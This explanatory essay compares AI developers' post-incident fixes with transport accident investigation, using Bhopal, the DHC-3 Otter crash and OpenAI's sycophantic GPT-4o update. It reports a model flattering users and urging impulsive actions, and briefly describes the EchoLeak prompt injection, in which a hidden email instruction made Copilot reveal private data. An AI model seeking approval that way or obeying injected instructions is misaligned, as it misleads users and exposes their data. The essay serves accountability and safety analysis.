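# Tracking whether AI developers' fixes after incidents address root causes

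## What counts as fixing the cause of an incident

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the company that built it usually announces a fix, but people outside the company seldom check whether the fix removed the cause of the harm. In transport, by contrast, public investigators have for decades established why crashes happened, published requests for specific changes, and kept a file open on each request until they judged the recipient's response. Comparing AI with that practice requires a few defined terms, which are easiest to introduce with an invented case.

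Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of an adult painkiller to give a feverish toddler, and it names a dose that could damage the child's liver. The parent reads the packet before giving the drug, then posts the exchange online. The company adds a line to the chatbot's instructions telling it not to give dosing advice for children. A week later, a grandmother asks how to divide an adult tablet for somebody who weighs twelve kilos, and the chatbot gives her the same dose.

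The first exchange is an incident, meaning an event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes them, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. The wider definition is better for studying fixes, because a near miss can have the same causes as actual harm.

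The trigger is the last event or change before the incident, without which it would not have happened when it did. Here the trigger is the parent's question; in other cases it is an update the company released the day before. A root cause is a condition in the design, training, testing or organisation that made the incident possible and would produce similar ones while it lasts. If the company's training favoured full, confident answers over referring the parent to a pharmacist, and nobody tried the model on children's doses before release, those are two root causes, and there may be others. A contributing factor makes an incident likelier or worse without being enough to produce it, such as the late hour or a screen layout that makes a guess look like a printed label.

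The added line is a patch, a change that stops or hides the observed failure but leaves its root causes in place. A root-cause fix removes or controls a root cause, so that variants of the incident also stop, including the grandmother's. If the company had replied that its terms of use warn customers against relying on the chatbot for medical advice, that would have been a blame shift, an account or remedy that places the fault on someone who had little power over the conditions that produced the incident.

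A patch is reasonable as first aid, because the company can add its line within the hour, while retraining may take weeks and other parents will ask in the meantime. The patch becomes a failure if the company then treats the case as finished. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a real hospital that did roughly this. A surgeon had put the wrong lens into a cataract patient's eye. The hospital's review found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. Its action plan included a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for picking the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double-checking. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted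 the wrong lens in a different patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. This single case was picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such plans fail. The protocol also comes close to shifting blame, although a surgeon has more say over the lens than a parent has over a chatbot.

### Investigator, regulator and company

In transport, three parties divide the work after an accident. An investigator finds the causes and recommends changes. A regulator writes binding rules and can penalise whoever breaks them. The company, such as an airline or aircraft maker, changes the product or the way it operates.

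In the United States the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a small federal agency. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975) lets it subpoena witnesses and documents, but it has no authority to make anyone carry out its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, a 2016 briefing for Congress. The NTSB's *On FAA Reauthorization* (2023) explains that the agency also cannot set operating standards and does not certify organisations, people or equipment. The Department of Transportation, agencies inside it such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and other federal and state bodies have the power to regulate.

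A recommendation in this sense is a numbered, published request that a named party, the addressee, take a stated action. The addressee may refuse. Even the Secretary of Transportation may do so, although *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

The arrangement often works anyway. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's trim mechanism unscrew in flight, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The NTSB addressed its requests to the American and Canadian regulators and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The manufacturer then rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new lock ring every time mechanics repair or dismantle the mechanism. Previously, mechanics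 had to judge whether the old ring could be reused.

Congress created the NTSB in 1966 inside the new Department of Transportation, then took it out in the 1974 act because an accident inquiry has to examine the regulator's own rules and may end by criticising its officials. Congress declared that no federal agency could do that properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* gives the same explanation, noting that the department both runs and regulates parts of the transport system and that an accident may point to defects in that system. A further benefit, which the Congressional Research Service's briefing touches on, is that the public sees what the investigator thinks would prevent the next accident before anyone has reduced it to what seems affordable. This is because the NTSB deliberately leaves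 costs and benefits out of its recommendations, which a regulator can seldom do.

The drawback of this arrangement is that recipients can ignore good advice for a very long time. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in her *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2026) that the Board first asked the FAA to require collision-avoidance equipment in all civil aircraft after a crash in 1969, and that it took two more decades and an order from Congress to get such a system into service. In 2008 the Board pressed for ADS-B In, a newer technology that shows pilots the traffic around them. By Homendy's account, it could have warned the helicopter crew, who received no warning, 48 seconds before the impact. In *Statement from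 NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), half a year after the Board issued 50 recommendations on the collision, she credited Congress with significant steps but said the country was no closer to closing many of the serious gaps. Homendy is hardly a neutral judge of how the FAA received her own agency's advice, but the advice and the FAA's replies are public, so anyone can check her account.

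AI companies so far handle their own incidents with little involvement from regulators or independent investigators. The developer usually finds the cause, decides what would count as a fix, carries it out, and reports on all of this in a postmortem, its own written account of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the major regulations, standards and frameworks give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report certain serious incidents to an authority. But there seems to be no standing body that investigates AI incidents across companies the way the NTSB investigates crashes, except when the AI is driving a vehicle the NTSB already covers.

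### Where a developer can make a change

An AI developer can make a fix in at least eight places, several of them in training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in a passage quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2025) that it takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on ideal answers written by people, and then has it write its own answers, which a set of reward signals scores. Training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. So the developer can change the training data (the texts and sample answers) or the reward signals. It can also change the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, by training it further or going back to an earlier version.

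Other changes leave the model as it is. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and editing it takes minutes. Filters are separate programs that screen questions or answers and block some of them. Product design covers what surrounds the model, including who may use it, what the screen shows, and whether a question about a child's medicine brings up a poison helpline number. The company can also change its own practices. Release testing determines which faults it looks for before release, and staffing determines whether anyone has the time to look and the authority to delay a release.

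A fault that harmed nobody shows how these places connect. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward signal, meant to teach the chatbot a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy, and OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped spread it.

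OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the mentions, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. Because the habit can return when the instruction is removed, it is still in the model's weights. The instruction was a patch, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI had changed the reward and the data for later training and could not easily do so for a model it had already trained. This is all OpenAI's own account, which may be so frank because little was at stake.

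Whether a change is a patch or a root-cause fix depends on what caused the incident, not on which of the eight places the developer changed. If a badly worded system prompt produced the failure, rewording it removes the cause. Retraining a model on only the one question that embarrassed the developer, however, may be just an expensive patch. Some kinds of fix do tend to hold better than others.

### The dispute over the phrase "root cause"

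Many safety researchers dislike the term "root cause". Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, because an overt failure requires several faults at once. The 2012 essay *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* applies the same idea to software, arguing that an outage happens only when several causes combine and that removing any one of them would prevent it. One reason people keep finding a single cause, the essay suggests, is that engineers who are uncomfortable talking about failure want the investigation to be over, and a simple cause ends it sooner.

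The official finding on the Washington collision supports Cook, because naming a single root cause would mean leaving out most of it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* names as causes the FAA's placing of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review such routes regularly or to act on earlier recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also says that the helicopter crew did not keep clear of the airliner by sight, that one person in the control tower was working two combined positions under a high workload, and that the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far their altimeters could err, so the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude. It then lists five contributing factors. The NTSB made 50 recommendations to six different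 bodies, 33 of them to the FAA.

A second, more fundamental objection is that the facts of an incident don't determine where to stop tracing its causes. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people and complex machinery fail together, argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". In the painkiller case, the chatbot gave the dose because training favoured complete answers. Training favoured them because users rate them highly, and the company went by user ratings because its competitors did. Every step could be true, and an analyst could stop at any of them. Peerally and colleagues write that hospital teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out whatever lies beyond the organisation's remit or capacity. A company that investigates itself has the same temptation to stop at a convenient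 cause, such as the user or a slip that somebody has already corrected.

Both objections are sound, and they count against looking for a single true cause, but much less against the claim that some of the conditions behind an incident outlast it. A workable approach is to assume several causes and ask whether removing each one would have prevented this incident, and whether it would have prevented others like it. If Cook is right, the answer to the first question is yes for every cause, even the parent's decision to ask, so only the second can distinguish between them. Stopping that parent from asking would not have helped the grandmother, but changing what training rewards probably would have.

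"Others like it" could mean the same dose in different words, or every overconfident medical answer the chatbot gives. A company will usually prefer the narrower reading, so whoever applies the test should state the class of incidents before judging the fix. The test also fails when either of two conditions would have been enough to cause the incident. Removing only one changes nothing, so the test wrongly rules out both, which is a reason to try removing them together. The test doesn't eliminate Rasmussen's stop-rule, but it suggests a better one than convenience, which is to keep tracing causes back as long as an identifiable party could change the next one. The NTSB follows a similar principle when it addresses its recommendations to the organisations best able to take corrective action. After the Washington collision, one of the six was the committee that writes the technical standard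 for collision-avoidance equipment in helicopters.

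## Reconstructing the causes that a fix must answer

To judge a fix, someone first has to work out what it should have fixed. Accident investigators do this in a fairly standard order. They preserve the evidence, build a timeline, list the barriers that should have stopped the event, ask why each one failed, test the suspected causes and decide where to stop.

The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in December 1984 shows what each step adds. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide chemical plant and set off a violent reaction. The escaping gas killed about 2,000 people by conservative estimates (Leveson, 2011, *Engineering a Safer World*). The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had been washing out pipes. Nobody had inserted the metal disk that should have backed up the valves between those pipes and the tank.

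### The order of work

Evidence should be preserved before a repair is made, because the repair can destroy it. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2019) requires its contractors to preserve and document an accident scene as far as they control it. For an AI company, the equivalent of the scene is the exact version of the model, its system prompt, its filters and settings, and the conversation itself. Editing the system prompt to stop the harm alters that scene, so the company should save a copy first. It should also keep its paperwork, including approval routes and documented safeguards, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the records that may show whether a management decision contributed to the incident.

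The timeline should start well before the first visible event. A short timeline of Bhopal covers a few hours, from the pipe washing to the wind carrying gas over the neighbourhood. A longer one includes a safety audit two years earlier, which had noted leaking valves and cleaning without the disk, and a similar leak the year before, whose causes nobody established. It also includes the decision to switch off the tank's refrigeration to save money. The operating manual set a limit of 5°C, but the plant usually stored the chemical at nearly 20°C, and managers raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match.

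*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter, describes two ways to widen such a timeline. Barrier analysis examines the defences, and change analysis looks for what differed from times when nothing went wrong. Both are among the four common methods in DOE's (2024) standard on causal analysis.

The Bhopal plant had plenty of barriers against a gas leak. A scrubber should have neutralised the gas, a flare tower should have burned it, and water jets should have knocked it out of the air. But the scrubber was out of service, and the gas escaped at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could have handled. The water jets reached 40 to 50 feet, while the gas left its stack at 108 feet. Staff sounded the public siren two hours after they detected the leak and switched it off five minutes later, in line with company policy.

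These barriers failed largely because of management decisions rather than the pipe washer's actions. Demand for the chemical had fallen, and Union Carbide was pressing the plant to cut its losses. Managers had halved the operating and maintenance staff and abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. This cost-cutting had been weakening several defences that looked separate on paper.

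Each suspected cause then needs a test. *Investigation report terminology*, published by Australia's accident investigator, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the accident would probably have done less harm, or another contributing factor would probably have been absent. This definition covers both triggers and root causes. The last condition matters most for Bhopal because it brings in the cost cuts. Without them, the refrigeration would probably have been running.

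Investigators check that a suspected factor existed and that it influenced the incident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* adds a test of importance, for factors that matter to safety whether or not they contributed to the incident under investigation. The bureau also has its teams weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis.

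The last step is deciding where to stop tracing causes. Leveson, like Rasmussen, warns against stopping wherever is convenient, and one of her examples is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables, but the pilot managed to land. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and decided only to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

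Labeling something a cause can affect how urgently it gets fixed. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a service bulletin with a modification to the A300's flight control computers, but the bulletin only recommended the change because nobody had named the computers as a cause of those incidents. China Airlines put the change off until the computers next needed repair, and the aircraft crashed without it.

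### Fault trees and CAST

Investigators can organise their findings in several ways, and the choice affects which causes they see. A fault tree starts with the harm at the top and works down through the conditions that could produce it. An AND gate means all the conditions below it had to hold, and an OR gate means any one was enough.

If the company whose chatbot named a dangerous dose for a toddler also had a filter for medical answers, the dose would reach the parent only if the model wrote it AND the filter missed it. If the model does so once in 100 such questions, the filter misses one in ten, and the two failures are independent, the parent sees the dose once in 1,000. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption of independence. If the odd phrasing that leads the model to write the dose also makes the filter miss it, the true figure could be as high as one in 100. Under an OR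 gate, where any one failure is enough, the chances of rare failures roughly add up.

A fault tree requires an analyst to state which conditions had to combine to cause an incident, and others can easily check it. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the engineer Simon Mylius tried to draw fault trees for AI incidents, using language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. This method can produce hypotheses, but public reports seldom contain the evidence to test them.

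Leveson criticizes fault trees because they tend to focus on parts that broke, and in many accidents no part did. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, killing 193 people, the people who designed the ship, ran the harbour and set the timetable had each made decisions that were sensible given what they knew and dangerous only in combination. She says a 1970s attempt to add management failures to fault trees ended up as a general checklist. Her objection applies with some force to AI, because a model that gives a wrong dose is doing what its training made likely, without anything having broken.

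Her alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, an accident model), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst names the hazard and the rules that should have contained it, then maps who was supposed to control whom and what feedback the controllers received. After setting out the events and physical failures, the analyst works up the map level by level. The analyst then examines how the levels communicated and how controls weakened over time, and ends with recommendations. At each level, the analyst mainly asks why the controller's action made sense to it at the time. This partly guards against hindsight, since the safer choice often becomes obvious only once everyone knows the outcome.

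Leveson works through a fictional chemical plant, Citichem, where water again reaches a chemical that must stay dry. The operations manager moves the only working level gauge from the spare tank to the main one. His decision looks less reckless given what he knew. He believed the spare tank was empty and thought an emergency unlikely, new gauges were two weeks away, and nobody had told him that maintenance had found water in the main tank. Disciplining him would change none of this. Leveson's analysis leads instead to channels for reporting problems, a hazard analysis before any restart, and a review of why the plant had run out of safety-critical spare parts.

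*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists CAST studies of the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. It also suggests that an AI developer that had already mapped its controls with STPA, a sister method, could begin a CAST investigation quickly after a serious incident.

CAST also has limitations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that an analysis of this kind is valid only within the scope the analyst sets, and that a very detailed scope makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. CAST also deliberately leaves out who was at fault and by how much. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for a kind of flight recorder for groups of AI agents, argues that courts, insurers and regulators also need to know this. In practice, limited access may be the bigger obstacle. An outsider can draw a fault tree from published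 facts, but cannot find out why a launch looked sensible to a manager without talking to the manager or reading the emails.

### What an investigator of an AI agent needs to see

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this tradition to AI agents, which are systems that act for a user by browsing, writing code or making purchases. They sort causes into three groups. System factors are what the developer built: the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool, or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice wrongly. Ezell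 and colleagues say that this last group describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. An analysis that stops at "the agent misunderstood the request" therefore misses the underlying causes, much like one that stops at "the baggage handler forced the door".

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their worked example. A malicious email could carry hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. From public information, the researchers could tell that the scaffolding failed to catch the instructions going in or the data coming out, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. These two causes call for different fixes,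 and without the logs nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether its patch addressed the right one.

The records that would settle such questions fall into three groups.

| Records | What they include | What outsiders usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its answers and actions, times | Nearly all of it, except what a user saves or publishes |
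| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, training methods, change logs, scaffolding code, access to the model | Change logs, scaffolding code, and any access beyond the public product |
| Tool information | Which tools, which versions, what they allowed, their errors and their state at the time | What the tool did in this case; general manuals are often public |

The model's written reasoning is often the most revealing record, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

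Public catalogues show how much the gaps matter. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) had experts label 41 cases from the AI Incident Database with each system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. The experts marked 51% of the labels "potential" rather than "known". Goals are nearly always known, so the share was probably higher for causes. If every goal label was "known", about 61% of the other labels were "potential". These figures come from a small sample in 2022, but the database still relies on news articles and voluntary submissions.

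### Rerunning the incident

A developer that has kept the old model can come close to rerunning it with one fault removed. This gives AI investigators an advantage over aviation investigators, who can't fly the same aircraft again in this way.

The simplest test is to replay the saved input on the same version, with the same system prompt and settings, and see whether the failure returns. The investigator can then swap in the previous version, or remove one line of the prompt, to see whether that change affects the result. For agents, the surroundings have to match too. If a shopping agent bought the wrong item, the investigator needs the web page and the contents of the basket as they were at the time. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of each tool for this reason.

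A second test, ablation, removes one suspected change at a time. This takes minutes for a filter or a prompt, but for a change in training the developer must retrain the model without it. Ablation can also mislead when changes interact. Three changes may each look harmless when added alone but do damage together, so a thorough test covers all eight combinations. Few companies are likely to pay for eight training runs to explain one incident.

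A less expensive method is to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. An investigator can ask each copy the same questions. If the fault is absent from one and present in the next, the main suspected cause is whatever training used between the two. This shows when the fault appeared but doesn't explain it, because a reward signal may have been pushing the model toward it long before then.

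Randomness complicates all three tests. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so one replay without the failure proves very little. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, an investigator who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 tries to reduce that chance to 5%. Detecting a cause that raises the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes far more tries. Reusing the original random seed, the number that determines the sequence of chance choices, makes a replay more faithful but tests only one of the many answers the model might give.

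The material may also be gone. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't query it, and the company itself may not have kept the surrounding software working. Companies also delete conversations. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Deletion protects users, who have good reasons not to give investigators months of private chats. But redacting a conversation can remove the detail that set off the failure. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose secure access on the developer's premises, so investigators can test the model without taking the data away.

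### OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a good case because the company published two accounts of it within a week. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to systems that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the chatbot, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

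OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

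The first account gave only one cause, too much weight on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second account deserves the praise, and it contains enough detail to draw a tree of causes.

The top event in the fault tree is a sycophantic model in general use. For that to happen, training had to produce such a model and the checks before release had to miss it, so both causes were necessary.

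The training branch begins with several changes that OpenAI tested separately and then combined. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It also found cases in which memory, the feature that carries details from one chat to another, contributed to the sycophancy.

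The second branch has four checks under it, joined by AND because all four had to fail.

- The offline tests, run on prepared questions, looked good. None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems.
- The A/B test, which gave the new model to a small group of users, suggested that they liked it.
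- The safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good numbers and launched.

The A/B test was weaker than it appeared because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that fed the new reward signal. A model trained to earn approval was bound to do well on a test of approval, so the failure of this barrier shared a cause with the fault it should have caught. Fault trees handle this kind of dependence between failures badly.

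CAST is more useful for explaining why the managers overruled the testers. Their decision made sense at the time, since they had favourable figures to weigh against a few people's unease, and nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Under the process they followed, faults of personality did not block a launch. OpenAI attributes that to its failure to see how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI's account omits who made the decision and whether a deadline or a competitor influenced it, which a CAST analyst would ask next.

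The evidence is stronger for the release-process branch than for the training branch. OpenAI knows its own release process directly, but it describes the training causes as an "early assessment" and says the changes "may have played a part". Neither account reports an ablation, such as retraining without the ratings signal. The rollback provides some evidence, because the behaviour receded afterwards, but OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

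OpenAI's promises line up with the branches as follows.

| Cause | What OpenAI promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings signal and a weakened primary reward | Give long-term satisfaction more weight; refine core training techniques | How to measure long-term satisfaction |
| Memory, and changes that did harm only in combination | Nothing specific | Whether anyone would test changes in combination before the final model |
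| No release test for sycophancy | Add one, and broaden the offline tests | The pass mark |
| An A/B test that favoured agreeable answers | Improve the A/B experiments | What to measure besides approval |
| Testers' doubts that could not stop a launch | Let behaviour problems block a launch, even without firm numbers | Who decides |
| Release to everyone within two days | An opt-in trial phase "in some cases" | Which cases |

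In the second account, OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and any user can check whether it does. The promises in this account mostly address the release branch, and address it well. The promises about training come from the first account, which was written before OpenAI published its fuller diagnosis, and the second account's list of improvements includes nothing about reward signals. If OpenAI did only what is on that list, it would be more likely to catch the next sycophantic model but no less likely to train one.

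Neither account can show whether OpenAI kept these promises, since both date from the week of the rollback and set no deadlines. One promise that OpenAI had visibly kept by 2026 addresses none of the causes in the table. In the first account, OpenAI said users would be able to choose among several default personalities, and ChatGPT later offered them, including the Nerdy personality behind the goblin problem. That problem is little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its other promises, since a release test for sycophancy could work perfectly and still not detect it.

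## Issuing a recommendation and tracking it until it is closed

After its sycophantic update, OpenAI wrote its own list of improvements, set no deadlines and had nobody outside the company to report to. An accident investigator who has found the causes writes recommendations for other people to carry out. The investigator sends each one to a party that can act on it, and keeps a file open until the response is good enough or there is no point in asking again. How well this works depends a good deal on how the recommendation is worded. If two honest readers could disagree about whether the recipient has done what it asked for, the file may stay open for years, or the investigator may close it when the recipient has done very little.

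### What makes a recommendation checkable

A checkable recommendation has one addressee with the power to act, calls for one action, follows from a finding, and makes clear what evidence would show that the action is complete. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates American pipelines, gives a good example in a report to Congress (PHMSA, 2025). The NTSB had asked PHMSA to audit the drug-testing programme of one operator, Beta Offshore, to ensure that the company followed the rules on testing after accidents. PHMSA had the authority to inspect, and it would be straightforward to check whether the audit had taken place.

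The NTSB addresses its recommendations to whoever is best able to act, including private companies as well as public bodies, according to its *Status Explanation*. Nobody in particular would be accountable for ignoring a letter to "the industry". If several parties need to act, the NTSB can send them all the same recommendation and track each one's answer separately.

Asking for one action per recommendation matters because the addressee may do only part of what the investigator wants. In 2018 the NTSB wanted cockpit voice recorders to keep 25 hours of sound instead of two, because recorders had been overwriting evidence before anyone could retrieve it. It made one recommendation for newly built aircraft and another for aircraft already in service. In February 2026 the FAA required the longer recording in new aircraft only, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The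 FAA had earlier estimated that extending the rule to existing airliners could affect about 13,500 aircraft. Because there were two recommendations, the NTSB could credit the FAA for the first and keep pressing for the second, whereas any single verdict on a combined recommendation would have been misleading.

The finding gives the reason for the recommended action. Recipients sometimes propose a different remedy, and the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* says the agency will accept one that achieves the same safety objective. Without the finding, nobody could tell whether the substitute was as good.

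Evidence of completion tends to get the least attention. The NTSB's general guidance asks every recipient to explain what it has done or intends to do and to propose a timeline, but neither of the two recommendations that PHMSA printed specifies which documents would show that it had been carried out. This omission matters much more for a request to "improve" or "strengthen" something than for an audit, which produces its own records.

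### The DHC-3 Otter

In 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, killing ten people. An actuator in the Otter's tail sets the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that helps the pilot hold the nose up or down. A clamp nut holds the actuator together, and a lock ring stops the nut from turning. With the ring missing, the nut unscrewed in flight and the aircraft fell at more than 9,500 feet per minute, according to the NTSB's *Flight Control System Failure Leads to Fatal Floatplane Crash* (2023). The US Navy raised about 85% of the aircraft from the seabed. Investigators began examining the wreckage and found within days that the actuator had come apart.

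Seven weeks after the crash, before its final report, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation (NTSB, 2022). It asked the FAA and its Canadian counterpart, Transport Canada, to require every DHC-3 operator to immediately carry out a one-time inspection of the lock ring, following specified instructions. This wording is close to ideal because it sets out who must act, what they must require, of whom, and how. The manufacturer had already sent operators a letter asking for the same check. According to the aviation magazine Skies, the NTSB accepted that the letter would adequately address the problem if everyone followed it, but pointed out that it was "only advisory". By 2 November the FAA had published an order that made the inspection compulsory and told operators to report their results.

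The final report came a year later and addressed why a ring could go missing unnoticed and why its absence was fatal. Three of its recommendations, A-23-6, A-23-7 and A-23-8, went to the manufacturer, then called Viking Air and now De Havilland Canada. The NTSB closed all three on 15 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Problem the investigators found | What the manufacturer did |
|---|---|---|
| A-23-6 | Mechanics had to judge whether a used lock ring was still fit to fly | Revised the maintenance manual to make the ring a single-use part |
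| A-23-7 | Some aircraft had unapproved moisture seals, which could make the actuator harder to assemble correctly | Sent all operators a notice that the seals were not approved and asked anyone who found one to get in touch |
| A-23-8 | Maintenance instructions could let serious assembly errors go undetected | Added steps to the manual, such as checking that the nut sits fully against the bearing and that the top eye turns freely |

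The two manual changes should last because mechanics will see them at every repair. The notice about the seals is weaker because it only describes a hazard and repeats an existing rule that operators may fit only approved parts. Transport Canada had already pointed out in the *CASA 2022 04* alert (2022) that the seal was not part of the aircraft's approved design. The NTSB's account of the closure does not give the number of seals found or removed. The NTSB thought an advisory letter insufficient for the rings in 2022 but accepted a notice for the seals in 2026, which is a little odd.

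This has two reasonable explanations. A manufacturer can rewrite its manual, but it can't order owners to alter aircraft they already have, so a notice may be about the most it could do. The seals were also less dangerous than a missing ring, because the main concern was that they could speed up the unscrewing once the ring was gone.

By the time of closure, American operators also faced a stronger requirement. When the FAA certified the Otter in 1952, no rule required a second lock on a critical control linkage. A 1996 rule required one where losing the first would prevent safe flight and landing, but only for new designs. The NTSB therefore issued a separate recommendation asking the FAA and Transport Canada to make Otter operators add a second lock for the nut. Transport Canada's directive of December 2024 ordered repeated inspections and left the second lock optional. The FAA's *Airworthiness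 Directives; Viking Air Limited* (2025) proposed making it compulsory within 330 hours of service, at an estimated $2,240 for each of 64 American aircraft. The final rule, as published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, kept that requirement. It took effect on 29 September 2025, according to the federal rule-tracking website FR Tracker (2025).

The manual changes make it less likely that a mechanic leaves the ring out. The second lock is meant to keep the aircraft flyable if one does. Anyone who looked up only the three closed recommendations would miss this design change, which addresses what investigators called a single point of failure.

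### Rewriting "improve safety testing"

Suppose an investigator had looked into the chatbot that named a dangerous painkiller dose for a toddler, and recommended that the company "improve safety testing". The company could add a single question to its tests and truthfully reply that it had done so. A checkable version might read:

> The investigation found that nobody had tested the model on children's doses before release. The company that operates the chatbot should adopt a release test of at least 3,000 questions about children's medicines, some giving only the patient's weight, and withhold any version that names a dose above the limit on the packet. Within 90 days, it should send the investigator the questions, the written release rule and the results for the current version.

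The test includes questions that give only a weight because the grandmother asked about somebody weighing twelve kilos. The figure of 3,000 questions is calculated in the same way as the 300 tries needed to catch a 1% fault in a replay. If the chatbot named a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 such questions, a run of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance of showing none. A run with no dangerous doses would therefore be fair evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided the test questions resemble what parents really ask.

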